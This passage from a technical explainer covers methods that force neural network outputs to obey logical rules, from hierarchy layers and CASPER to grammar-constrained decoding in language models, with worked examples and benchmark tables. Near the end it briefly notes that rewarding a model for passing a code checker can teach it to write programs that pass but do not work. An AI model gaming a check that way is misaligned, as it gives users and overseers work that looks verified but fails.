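One such layer, C-HMCNN, handles class hierarchies, with rules such as "leopard implies cat". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz introduced it in 2020 and describe it fully in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021). It replaces each class's score with the highest score among the class and all its subclasses. If the network gives leopard 0.6 and cat 0.5, the layer raises cat to 0.6 and leaves leopard at 0.6. A program that outputs every label above some threshold then can't output leopard without cat, whatever the threshold.

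The new scores are not conditional probabilities. Suppose the network gives leopard 0.9 and cat 0.1. Exact conditioning treats each score as evidence about the other label and gives 0.47 for leopard and 0.53 for cat. C-HMCNN always raises a superclass's score to match a higher subclass score, so it gives 0.9 for both. If the animal is a spotted dog, the leopard label was already wrong, and the layer makes the cat label wrong too.

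The layer also needs its own training loss. Suppose a picture shows a serval, and the network gives leopard 0.3 and cat 0.1. The layer raises cat to 0.3 to match leopard's score. With ordinary cross-entropy, raising the leopard score then reduces the loss for the correct label "cat". The gradient for leopard is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, so training raises the score of the incorrect label "leopard". The gradient for cat's own score is zero, so training leaves it unchanged.

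Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's loss lets a correct parent take a subclass's score only if that subclass is also correct. The gradients become 1.4 for leopard and −10 for cat, so training lowers the leopard score and raises the cat score. They prove that this loss never pushes a class's score in the wrong direction. The ordinary loss gets worse as the hierarchy gets deeper. If ten correct superclasses all take their scores from one wrong subclass, training raises that subclass's score until it reaches 10/11, or about 0.91.

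With this loss, a network can learn when borrowing is useful. In one experiment, a very small network had to classify points in a square. The subclass was a small rectangle, and the parent class was that rectangle plus a larger one. The parent never borrowed the subclass's score when the small rectangle lay inside the large one, borrowed it for 85 percent of the subclass's points when the two partly overlapped, and borrowed it for all of them when the two were apart. Learning two separate rectangles as one class is hard for such a small network, so it used the subclass's score instead.

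### Rules with "and" and "not"

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extended the method to if-then rules with several conditions, and called the result CCN. For example, if a medical image shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it must show the lower part. The layer scores a "not" condition as one minus the label's score, and conditions joined by "and" as the lowest of their scores. If abdomen scores 0.9, middle 0.2 and upper 0.3, the conditions together score min(0.9, 0.8, 0.7) = 0.7, so the layer raises the score for lower abdomen to at least 0.7.

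With a threshold of 0.5, the program outputs "abdomen, lower abdomen", as the rule requires. With a threshold of 0.75, it would output "abdomen" and none of its parts, which breaks the rule. So the guarantee holds for every threshold only when the rules don't contain "not"; for rules that do, the threshold must be chosen in advance.

CCN only adds labels, and it outputs the smallest set that contains the network's own labels and obeys the rules. It finds this set in time proportional to the number of rules. This works only if no label depends, through a chain of rules, on its own absence. Otherwise there may be several smallest sets or none, and finding one can take exponential time.

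Adding labels can't enforce "no animal is both a leopard and a serval", because a prediction with both labels must lose one. CCN+ handles general clauses like this by lowering scores as well as raising them. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes this family of methods as clamping each prediction into an interval that keeps the answer consistent. If leopard's score is already fixed at 0.6, the rule caps serval's score at 0.4. Fixing serval's score first would cap leopard's instead, so the order matters.

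Rules like these are common in driving. *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, 2022) presents ROAD-R, a set of driving videos with a list of logical requirements for the labels. For example, a traffic light can't be both red and green, the same road user can't be both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and anything moving away must be a road user, such as a car or a pedestrian. The best models of the time broke at least one requirement in more than 90 percent of their predictions.

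A single inconsistent pair of labels is enough for a prediction to count as a violation, so the 90 percent figure is not the share of individual labels that were wrong. The models also date from 2022 or earlier. Still, the figure shows that training on correctly labelled videos had not taught these networks even very simple rules. Giunchiglia reports that models that used the requirements performed better and could guarantee compliance.

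### One branch for each allowed region

*MultiplexNet*, by Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, handles rules about numbers as well as labels. The user writes the rule as a list of regions, and the output must lie in at least one of them. The last layer of the network has a separate branch for each region, with a formula that can only produce values inside that region.

Suppose an output x must be at least 2 or at most −2. Let u be the network's raw output and let g(u) = ln(1 + exp(u)), which is always positive. One branch computes g(u) + 2 and the other computes −g(−u) − 2, so neither can fall between −2 and 2. For u = 0.5, the branches give 2.97 and −2.47. The network also learns a probability for each branch. The training loss is the average of the branches' losses, weighted by these probabilities, plus a term that depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread.

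This guarantee is as strong as a mask's, because forbidden values have zero probability even when the program draws its output at random. But the user must be able to list the regions, and some rules need exponentially many. The regions are also part of the network, so MultiplexNet can't represent a rule that changes with the input, such as a species list that depends on the camera's location (Pal and Li, 2026, *DisjunctiveNet*).

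Hoernle and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, under the rule that one of the 20 broader groups of classes must receive at least a fixed share of the probability.

| Method | Class accuracy | Group accuracy | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| Penalty in the loss | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Group first, then class | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

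MultiplexNet was the best at identifying the group by a small margin, but slightly worse than the plain network at identifying the class. The rule is questionable because it requires confidence even when the network lacks good evidence. If the required share is 0.95, a network that finds the right group 85.4 percent of the time must be overconfident by at least 9.6 percentage points on average.

### CASPER's guaranteed top choice

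CASPER is a layer for outputs that each take one of several values, such as a species, a digit or a cell on a map. It guarantees that the value with the highest probability is allowed. For a single output, it looks for the smallest change to the network's probabilities that makes an allowed value the most probable. The size of the change is the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared changes to each probability.

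Konathala and colleagues give an example with coloured shapes. The network assigns yellow a probability of 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2, but the rule says that the shape is yellow. To put yellow on top with the least change, CASPER averages yellow with the colour above it and adds a small margin. With a margin of 0.01, the result is 0.405 for yellow, 0.395 for the colour that had been ahead, and 0.2 for the third. A mask would give yellow a probability of 1 and the others 0. On the picture from the Kenyan camera, the two methods give:

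| Label | Base | Mask | CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 0.237 | 0.665 | 0.445 |
| Serval | 0.087 | 0.245 | 0.087 |
| Caracal | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Jaguar | 0.644 | 0 | 0.435 |

Both methods answer "leopard". Theorem 3 of the paper proves that, for a single output, CASPER always picks the allowed value that the network rated highest, as a mask does. The two methods therefore have the same top-1 accuracy.

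The probabilities from the mask and from CASPER have very different uses. A program that draws its answer at random from CASPER's output will give the forbidden answer, "jaguar", 43.5 percent of the time. CASPER also changes the odds between allowed labels. Leopard goes from 2.72 to 5.1 times as probable as serval, although the rule doesn't involve servals. And when CASPER corrects an answer, its confidence in the new answer can't be much above one half, because the forbidden answer remains only slightly less probable. Software that reports a species only when its probability is above 0.5 would report leopard with the mask but not with CASPER.

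In return, CASPER's log loss stays finite when the rule is wrong. If the animal is the escaped jaguar, the loss is 0.83 nats, compared with infinity for a hard mask. If it is a leopard, CASPER's loss is 0.81 nats, compared with 0.41 for the hard mask. CASPER's output resembles that of a soft mask whose penalty is always just large enough to change the top choice. CASPER makes no correction when the top choice is already allowed, even if a forbidden value is almost as probable.

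To save time, CASPER's layer approximates the nearest probabilities that satisfy the rule. Suppose the only allowed value has a probability of 0.1 and the others have 0.7 and 0.2. Ignoring the margin, the exact solution averages 0.1 and 0.7, giving 0.4 for each, and leaves 0.2 unchanged because it is already below 0.4. CASPER instead averages the allowed value with every value that started above it, so all three become 0.333. This avoids sorting the values, and the theorem shows that it doesn't affect which value ends up highest.

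### Settling the outputs one at a time

For a joint rule, CASPER sets the outputs one at a time, in an order the user chooses. At each step, it finds the values that the earlier choices still allow and picks the most probable one. Early choices can leave a later output with no allowed value.

Suppose that all big shapes are circles and all yellow shapes are triangles, and that the program chooses size, then colour, then shape. If it picks "big" and then "yellow", the shape would have to be both a circle and a triangle. Before training, a compiler finds such conflicts by combining rules, which logicians call resolution. Here it combines two rules: "small, or a circle" and "not yellow, or a triangle". No shape is both a circle and a triangle, so every shape must be "small, or not yellow". After picking "big", the program uses this new rule to exclude yellow.

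The compiler works backwards from the last output. For each output, it finds every set of rules that could leave that output with no allowed value, and adds a rule about the earlier outputs to prevent this. Konathala and colleagues prove that any values chosen so far that obey the rules can then be extended to a complete output, so the program never has to undo a choice.

Compiling takes time proportional to at most

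(r + n) · k^(w + 1)

where r is the number of rules, n is the number of outputs and k is the largest number of values an output can take. The exponent depends on w, the largest number of earlier outputs that any one output is linked to, counting the links that the new rules create. So CASPER has not escaped the exponential cost of compiling, which also limits probability circuits. It is fast when the user can state the problem in a way that keeps w small.

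Settling outputs in a fixed order can also produce a combination that is far from the most probable one. Suppose the network gives leopard 0.6 and serval 0.9, and the rule forbids both together. If leopard comes first, the program accepts it and has to reject serval. If the outputs are independent, that combination has a base probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. If serval comes first, the program accepts serval and rejects leopard, which has a base probability of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, six times as high. It therefore makes sense to settle the most reliable outputs first, but the order also affects w, and the fastest order to compile may not be the most accurate.

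### Routes, sums and Sudoku

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on the Warcraft route task, with maps of two sizes and a time limit of five seconds per training example. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid (connected and ending at the goal) and the percentage that also had the lowest total weight.

| Method | 12 × 12: valid | 12 × 12: cheapest | 30 × 30: valid | 30 × 30: cheapest |
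|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CTSketch (approximate) | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSoftLog (approximate) | 68.3 | 65.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER, training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| CASPER, prediction only | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER, both | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

Semantic probabilistic layers timed out even on the smaller maps. The approximate methods use the rule in training but don't check the final route, so on the large maps they did no better than a plain network. CASPER's routes were all valid, but on the large maps only 12.1 percent had the lowest possible cost, and 40.5 percent were within 10 percent of that cost.

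Almost all of the benefit came from applying CASPER at prediction time. Using it in training as well added only 0.4 points on the small maps and 0.6 on the large ones, which is within the variation between runs. Someone with a trained network could therefore add the layer without retraining.

The experiment uses an easier rule than "find a valid path", because enforcing that one directly would make w grow with the width of the map. Konathala and colleagues instead had the program choose a cell at each time step, adjacent to the previous one, and allowed it to revisit cells, which keeps w at 1. A separate step then cuts any loops out of the route, for CASPER and its competitors.

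This also makes the time-outs less conclusive. With a clock, every link leads forward in time, so the links form no loops. Ledaguenel and colleagues showed that both the best route and the total probability are fast to compute for such problems. A 30 by 30 map has at most about three million links in this form. A program written for this problem could probably have conditioned on the rule exactly, even though the general-purpose systems could not.

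On another task, the network had to read up to 1,024 handwritten digits and report both the digits and their sum. CASPER ensured that the reported sum always matched the reported digits. With 1,024 digits, each pass through the training data took 240 seconds. The sum was correct in 95.9 percent of cases for two digits, 84.5 percent for 16, 52.9 percent for 64 and 2.4 percent for 1,024.

Here the guarantee adds little, because any program can make the sum agree with the digits by adding them up, as CTSketch and three of the other methods did. In a separate test with 16 digits, applying CASPER at prediction time raised the accuracy of the sum from 4.3 to 84.0 percent. Simple addition would have done about as well, because the network read each digit correctly 98.9 percent of the time and so would read all 16 correctly in about 84 percent of cases.

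The Sudoku boards were also handwritten, with about 36 of the 81 cells filled in. One network read the digits and another completed the board. CASPER then corrected the result, a third network erased doubtful cells, and an ordinary logic program filled them in again. After CASPER's correction, 66.0 percent of the boards were entirely right, compared with 25.2 percent for CTSketch. The logic program then repaired many of the remaining errors, which narrowed the gap to 84.7 percent against 81.0 percent.

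Compiling the rules for a whole Sudoku board is impractical because each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others. In CASPER, Konathala and colleagues therefore applied the layer separately to each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. This doesn't guarantee a valid board, because correcting a row on its own can put the same digit twice in a column.

### Restoring the lost gradient

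Training through CASPER can't teach the network to prefer leopard to jaguar on the Kenyan picture. The layer averages the two probabilities, so its output, and therefore the loss, depends only on their sum. If the network gave leopard 0.4 and jaguar 0.481 instead of 0.237 and 0.644, the loss would be the same.

If the animal is a leopard, the loss is −ln 0.445, and its gradient with respect to CASPER's leopard output is −2.24. The layer divides this equally between the two averaged labels, so each receives −1.12. Training therefore pushes up jaguar's probability as strongly as leopard's, whereas a hard mask gives the forbidden logit no gradient. In general, the layer loses one direction of the gradient for each value it averages with the chosen value.

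The repair is to add a term to the loss:

(λ/2) · (squared distance between the network's probabilities and CASPER's)

Its gradient is λ times the difference between the two sets of probabilities. For λ = 1, that is −0.21 for leopard and +0.21 for jaguar, which changes the totals to −1.33 and −0.91, so training now favours leopard. Konathala and colleagues prove that the added gradient lies entirely in the lost directions, so it doesn't interfere with the part the layer passes on. The term is a form of penalty training, since it is zero whenever the network's own top choice is allowed.

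With this term, the share of optimal routes rose from 77.5 to 78.7 percent on the small Warcraft maps and from 11.0 to 12.1 percent on the large ones. Using the layer only at prediction gave 78.3 and 11.5 percent, and training through CASPER without the term did no better.

### Rules with numeric thresholds

Engineering rules often concern quantities, as in "if the room is hot, run the fan above 70 percent or turn on the chiller". CASPER can't handle continuous outputs. Pal and Li designed DisjunctiveNet for rules of this kind, including those that apply only to some inputs. It moves the network's output to the nearest allowed point, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. It handles all the outputs together, so users don't have to choose an order for them.

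Fast optimisation methods that also provide gradients need an allowed region without gaps, but some rules leave gaps. Suppose an output must lie between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, and the network predicts 4.5. If the program fills in the gap, the region becomes everything from 0 to 10, and 4.5 is accepted even though it breaks the rule.

Pal and Li solve this by including the distance before filling in the gap. On a graph with the output on the horizontal axis and its distance from 4.5 on the vertical axis, the nearest allowed points are 3, at a height of 1.5, and 7, at a height of 2.5. Filling in the gap now adds the points on and above the straight line between those two. The lowest point of the whole shape is still at 3, so the program returns 3, which is allowed.

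But if the network predicts 5, both 3 and 7 are at a distance of 2, so every point on the line between them is equally low, including the forbidden 5. The guarantee therefore requires a solver that always returns a corner of the shape, as the simplex method does.

When several rules apply at once, the program has to consider every combination of their alternatives, so four rules with three alternatives each produce 81 combinations. Handling each rule separately takes less computation, but the result can break the rules. Pal and Li also tested a compromise that combines only some rules. Combining just a few brought compliance close to the full method's, partly because most inputs activated only a few rules.

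The first test of the method was an artificial task, controlling the fan, chiller and pump of a cooling system under seven rules. The full method obeyed the rules every time. It also had a much lower prediction error than a plain network or one trained with penalties, especially on inputs unlike the training data. The correct answers came from an optimiser that followed the same rules, so enforcing them was almost certain to help. The full method took 28.6 milliseconds per prediction, compared with less than a microsecond for the plain network.

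The other test used real data and less reliable rules. The network had to identify blood cell types from gene activity. A typical rule required that if a certain gene was active enough, at least one of several cell types had to receive a minimum probability. This doesn't guarantee that any of those types will be the network's top choice.

With few training examples, the rules improved the F1 score. As the training set grew, the plain network caught up and eventually had the highest F1, although it broke the rules far more often. Full enforcement also gave a slightly lower F1 than approximate enforcement. These results are to be expected from fallible rules, which help a weak network more than a strong one. A program that used only the rules, without the data, had a much lower F1.

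DisjunctiveNet's outputs satisfied the rules for essentially 100 percent of the cells whose rules did not contradict one another. When the rules did conflict, no output could satisfy them all, so the program skipped the layer and returned the network's uncorrected output. Anyone relying on the guarantee should count how often this happens.

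## What changes when the output is generated one token at a time?

A language model generates text by repeated classification, with tokens as the labels. A typical vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. At each step, the network reads the prompt and the text so far, called the prefix, and gives every token a probability. The program draws a token, adds it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

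Constrained decoding adds a mask at every step. The user describes the valid texts, usually with a grammar, such as that of a programming language. The mask allows a token only if at least one valid text begins with the output so far followed by that token. It allows the end token only if the output so far is a valid text.

At each step, the mask allows only tokens that leave a prefix that can still become a valid text, and it allows the end token only when the text is already valid. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that any text that ends is therefore valid, but not that the text will end. A model may keep opening brackets until it reaches a length limit.

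### How a parser builds the mask

If the valid texts form a finite list, such as the titles in an encyclopedia, the program can store them in a tree and look up which tokens may come next. A programming language has infinitely many valid texts, so the program needs a parser, which reads text from left to right and keeps track of which grammar rules still apply and which brackets are open. Usually, a lexer first groups the characters into terminals, such as numbers, names and brackets, and the parser then checks the order of the terminals.

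A language model's tokens often don't line up with these terminals. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates the problem with a grammar that has two terminals. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and a valid text alternates B, C, B, C. The token "aba" contains a complete B and the first letter of another terminal. The mask should allow this token at the start of a text, because the unfinished terminal can still become a C. But the mask must then forbid the token "b", which would turn the unfinished terminal into a second B. A program that checked only finished terminals would allow the "b" and leave the text with no valid continuation.

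Checking every token in the vocabulary this way at every step is slow, so Park and colleagues' tool, GreatGramma, builds a table in advance of the tokens that can produce each sequence of terminals from each state of the lexer. For a simplified Python grammar and the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3, this preparation took 171 seconds, and each mask then took 30 milliseconds. A competing tool, SynCode, took 2,789 seconds to prepare and 71 milliseconds per mask. Another, Outlines, took 5 seconds to prepare but 13 seconds per token. SynCode also masked some valid tokens in the Go language, and a third competitor, XGrammar, failed on all three languages tested. These were versions from 2025 or earlier, so their developers may have fixed the errors since.

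The way a user writes the grammar affects how much work the parser does, but not which tokens the mask allows. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts allow the same tokens after every prefix. For example, one grammar might define a string of a's and b's as a letter followed by another string, and a second might define it as two shorter strings joined together. The first takes constant work per letter, but with the second, a parser that keeps every possible analysis has to record 499,500 new ways of splitting the text when it reads the thousandth letter.

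### Seventeen strings

Masking a single classification is the same as conditioning on the rule, but masking every step of a text generally differs from conditioning on the whole text being valid. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, show the difference with strings of five bits. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 strings has a probability of 1/32. The rule requires a string starting with 0 to continue with zeros, which allows 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

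Conditioning on the rule gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. Step-by-step masking allows both bits at the start, because each begins a valid string. The model therefore picks 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

| String | Base model | Conditioned on the rule | Masked at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
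| Each of the 16 starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the other 15 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The model gave all the valid strings equal probability, but masking makes 00000 sixteen times as probable as any other. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by the allowed mass at that step. For 00000, the allowed mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the next four, so its probability grows by a factor of 16. For a string that starts with 1, every token is allowed at every step, so its probability doesn't change. Conditioning divides the probability of every valid string by the same number, 17/32.

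The step-by-step distribution therefore obeys the rule but is farther from the base model than it needs to be. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.39 nats, compared with 0.63 for the conditioned distribution.

The same thing happens with ordinary text. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose model has to recommend a product from its catalogue. The model's most likely suggestion is "soccer shoes", which the shop doesn't sell. Among the products in stock, the model gives "used soccer shoes" a probability of 0.324 and "soccer gloves" 0.06. But it is likely to begin with "soccer", after which the mask allows only "gloves". As a result, masking raises the probability of the gloves to 0.6 and that of the used shoes to only 0.36.

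### The missing factor

To condition correctly, the program would need to know how likely each prefix is to end in a valid text. Let h(prefix) be the probability that the base model, continuing without a mask, produces a valid whole. Alpay and Senturk derive the correct probability of the next token v from Bayes' rule:

p(v | prefix, valid) = p(v | prefix) · h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

In the example, h is 17/32 before the first bit, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore 1/2 · (1/16) / (17/32), or 1/17. An ordinary mask only checks whether h is zero, so it treats all allowed tokens as equally likely to lead to an output that satisfies the rule. This is the same mistake as in the Monty Hall problem, where the mask ignored how likely each answer was to produce the list.

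A mask gives the correct next-token probabilities exactly when h is the same for every allowed token. Otherwise, the KL divergence between the masked and the correct probabilities at that step is at most ln(h_max/h_min), where h_max and h_min are the largest and smallest values of h among the allowed tokens. For the first bit, this bound is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.75 nats.

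Ye and colleagues show how much masking can distort the distribution over whole texts. Let the violation V be the probability that the base model generates an invalid text. By their Theorem 2.1, for any V there are a model and a set of valid texts for which the divergence of the masked distribution from the conditioned one is at least of the order of ln(1/(1 − V)).

The proof constructs such a model, which writes two letters, each A or B. The valid texts are AA and AB, with a probability of (1 − V)/2 each, and BA, which almost never occurs. The invalid text BB has nearly all the remaining probability. Both letters are allowed at the start, so the masked model begins with B with probability V and then has to write A. With V = 0.9, BA makes up 90 percent of the output, although it should almost never appear, and the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

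The theorem proves only that bad cases exist, although Ye and colleagues conclude that the bias is universal. Suppose the rule for the five-bit strings were that the last bit must be 1. Half of the base model's strings would be invalid, but masking would give each of the 16 valid strings a probability of 1/16, as conditioning does. The distortion depends on how unevenly the chance of a valid ending is spread over the allowed tokens, which the violation alone doesn't determine.

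### Corrections by drawing again

Computing h exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical for a large network. A program can still draw from the correct distribution by discarding some of the texts it generates.

Ye and colleagues' method draws a text with ordinary masking and multiplies the total probabilities that the model gave to the allowed tokens at each step, before masking. It accepts the text with a probability equal to this product, and otherwise starts again. In the five-bit example, it accepts 00000 with probability 1/16 and always accepts every other valid string, which makes all valid strings equally likely again.

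Each attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the allowed mass of whole texts, here 17/32, so the method needs as many attempts on average as redrawing from the unmasked model. To limit the number of draws, the user sets a maximum K. After K rejections, the program draws K new masked texts and picks one at random, weighted by their products. The result is then only approximately unbiased, but it is always valid. With K = 4 and an allowed mass of 0.1, the method averages about six draws instead of ten.

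In one test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had to name the database entry that matched a query, out of 4.6 million entries:

| Method | Relevance score | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.340 | 20 |
| Ordinary masking with a stored tree | 0.600 | 172 |
| New method, K = 1 | 0.640 | 20 |
| New method, K = 4 | 0.735 | 77 |

The mask made the largest difference. Ye and colleagues expect K = 1 to give the same quality as ordinary masking, so the 0.04 difference between the two is probably noise. The times are lower because Ye and colleagues replaced the tree with a sorted list that a graphics processor can search. On six other data sets, with a model already trained for the task, masking raised the average score only from 0.764 to 0.768, and the correction raised it to 0.800.

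*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of redraws by using each draw to rule out invalid continuations. The method, CARS, starts by drawing from the unmasked model. After each draw, it records every token that the grammar would have forbidden at each step of the text, and subtracts the probability of those continuations from all later draws. If the first draw in the five-bit example is 00101, CARS rules out every string that starts with 01 or 001, and the chance that the next draw is valid rises from 53 to 85 percent. Every accepted text, including the first, follows the conditional distribution exactly.

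Parys and colleagues tested the method by having a Llama model with 8 billion parameters translate 1,034 questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They counted a query as correct if it returned the right data.

| Method | Correct queries | Draws per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking at every step | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Redrawing without memory | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| AWRS (approximate) | 56.7% | 10 |
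| MCMC (approximate) | 56.9% | 10 |

So the distortion accounted for about five percentage points here, and removing it took only 11 percent more draws. CARS works less well when the model rarely produces valid texts and each failure rules out little. If a rule requires a certain token in position 20, a failed draw eliminates only texts that begin with the same 19 tokens. When two Qwen models wrote test files for a database program, none of the exact methods got 100 valid files out of 2,000 draws.

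### Predicting the missing factor

Özgü and colleagues instead estimate h with a small model called SHIM. To train it, they draw 1,000 unmasked texts for each grammar and record the parser state, the lexer state and the token at every step. They label each token by whether its finished text was valid, and a logistic regression learns to predict this label. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of the predicted probability of validity to the logit of each allowed token. This acts as a soft mask on top of the hard one, which still guarantees that the output obeys the grammar.

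SHIM was tested on 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The average KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.165 nats with masking alone and 0.038 with the logistic regression. Generating a text with SHIM took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for masking alone, probably because the corrected texts were shorter. An older sampling method, ASAp, took 16.6 seconds and had a divergence of 0.351, but it was limited to 100 samples per grammar, too few for it to converge.

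The results for SQL were less clear. The logistic regression improved on masking for three of the four queries, but on the fourth, which combined two tables, it raised the divergence from 0.251 to 0.375. SHIM gives the same correction to any two prefixes that leave the parser and lexer in the same state, even if the language model would continue them very differently. The experiment measured only closeness to the model's own distribution, so it doesn't show whether the SQL queries were correct more often.

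*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) estimates the missing factor for rules that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can check. The method can combine the automaton with a simple statistical model of the text. The estimates guide a procedure that generates several texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. This procedure needed far fewer parallel texts than a version guided by ordinary masks, and it guarantees a valid text within any token limit. According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), the distortion also affects speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a large one to check.

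### When masking costs correct answers

Masking distorts the probabilities, but it never makes a valid text less probable than in the base model, because it divides the text's probability by the allowed mass at each step, which is at most 1. If the checker that builds the mask accepts every correct answer, masking therefore can't lower the share of correct answers, apart from the effect of time limits. Masking lost five points on the SQL queries compared with exact conditioning, but more than half of the unmasked model's draws broke the grammar.

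The argument fails if the checker is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some valid texts. Incomplete checkers are common for program code, and they are an example of the fallible rule from the discussion of accuracy. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied a checker for TypeScript, a programming language in which each value has a type, such as number or text. The checker enforces grammar and types but doesn't support some features of the language, including imports, user-defined types and calls to functions defined later in the program.

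They compared generation with and without this mask on six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The main test was HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, of which they used 159. They ran each model ten times at each of three temperatures. A program counted as working if it passed all the tests for its task, and generation stopped after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the share of working programs was:

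| Model | With the mask | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 72.3% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.5% | 50.3% |

The pattern was the same at the other temperatures and on 390 tasks from another collection, MBPP, where only the weakest and strongest models were tested. Unmasked generation had the higher average in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22.

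In one task, for example, the model had to count even and odd palindromes, and it began to call a function, isPalindrome, that it would have defined a few lines later. TypeScript permits calling a function before its definition, but the checker doesn't. The model had already written "is", so the mask steered it to an existing function, isNaN, which tests whether a value is not a number. The finished program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution made the model loop until it reached the limit.

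Such conflicts were frequent. The checker rejected 982 (23 percent) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2 2B wrote without a mask. At temperature 0.1, 3.5 percent of Qwen-2.5's masked runs hit the time or token limit, which explains at most about a third of its ten-point loss. On tasks that Gemma-2 2B solved both with and without the mask, Biagiola and colleagues found that the model gave its masked and unmasked programs equal probability. This suggests that the mask does harm mainly when it blocks what the model was about to write.

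### A complete checker

To test this explanation, Biagiola and colleagues needed a language simple enough for a checker that accepts every valid text. They chose TOML, a format for configuration files, and 100 tasks in which a model had to produce a specified file. They then made the checker incomplete on purpose by forbidding optional features. The share of files that matched the reference exactly was:

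| Mask | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted names | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete mask never lowered the score, as the argument predicts. It raised the number of exact matches by 54 percent for the 2B model and by 2.5 percent for the 32B model. The masked 2B model beat the 32B model, whether or not the 32B model was masked. The 80B model gained nothing because it almost never made syntax errors. For such a model, the mask mostly guards against rare errors, which may still be worthwhile if another program reads the file and a single error would stop that program.

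Forbidding comments or dotted names did no harm, presumably because the models seldom used them here. Forbidding the space before the equals sign removed 97 percent of the 80B model's exact matches, even though "a=1" and "a = 1" mean the same thing in TOML. The harm depends on how often the model would otherwise write the forbidden text, and a rule that looks cosmetic to a programmer can block that text on nearly every line. Part of the loss is due to the experiment's limits of 60 seconds and 512 tokens, which 97 percent of these runs reached. But the 32B model never reached those limits and still lost more than a quarter of its exact matches when all optional spaces were forbidden.

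These results support using masks for output formats such as TOML and for choosing from a fixed list, as in the database test. For a full programming language, it makes sense to run the checker on programs the model wrote without a mask and count how many working ones it would have rejected. If the number is high, generating without a mask and compiling afterwards is probably better.

### Fine-tuning a model to its grammar

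If the checker can't be extended, engineers can train the model to avoid what the checker rejects. Biagiola and colleagues did this for TypeScript with reinforcement learning. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the checker and 0 otherwise, whether or not it solved the task. The share of working programs at temperature 0.1 changed as follows:

| Model and tasks | With the mask: before → after | Without it: before → after |
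|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0 → 32.1% | 35.7 → 32.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, MBPP | 44.9 → 46.6% | 50.4 → 48.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3 → 77.6% | 82.3 → 82.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1 → 76.3% | 79.5 → 80.1% |

Training roughly halved the gap for the larger model. For the smaller one on HumanEval, the gap almost closed, but only because the unmasked programs got worse. A reward for passing the checker can teach a model to write simple programs that pass but don't work. The training tasks also came from the same collections as the test tasks, so the gains on new tasks may be smaller.

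*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) rewards the content of the output instead. The program generates several candidates through the mask, so all are valid. A frozen copy of the original model then scores how probable each candidate is given the input, and how well the input can be reconstructed from the candidate. It computes these scores without the mask, because renormalised probabilities would hide how unlikely a forced token was. Neither score requires labelled examples. Training then makes the better-scoring candidates more probable.

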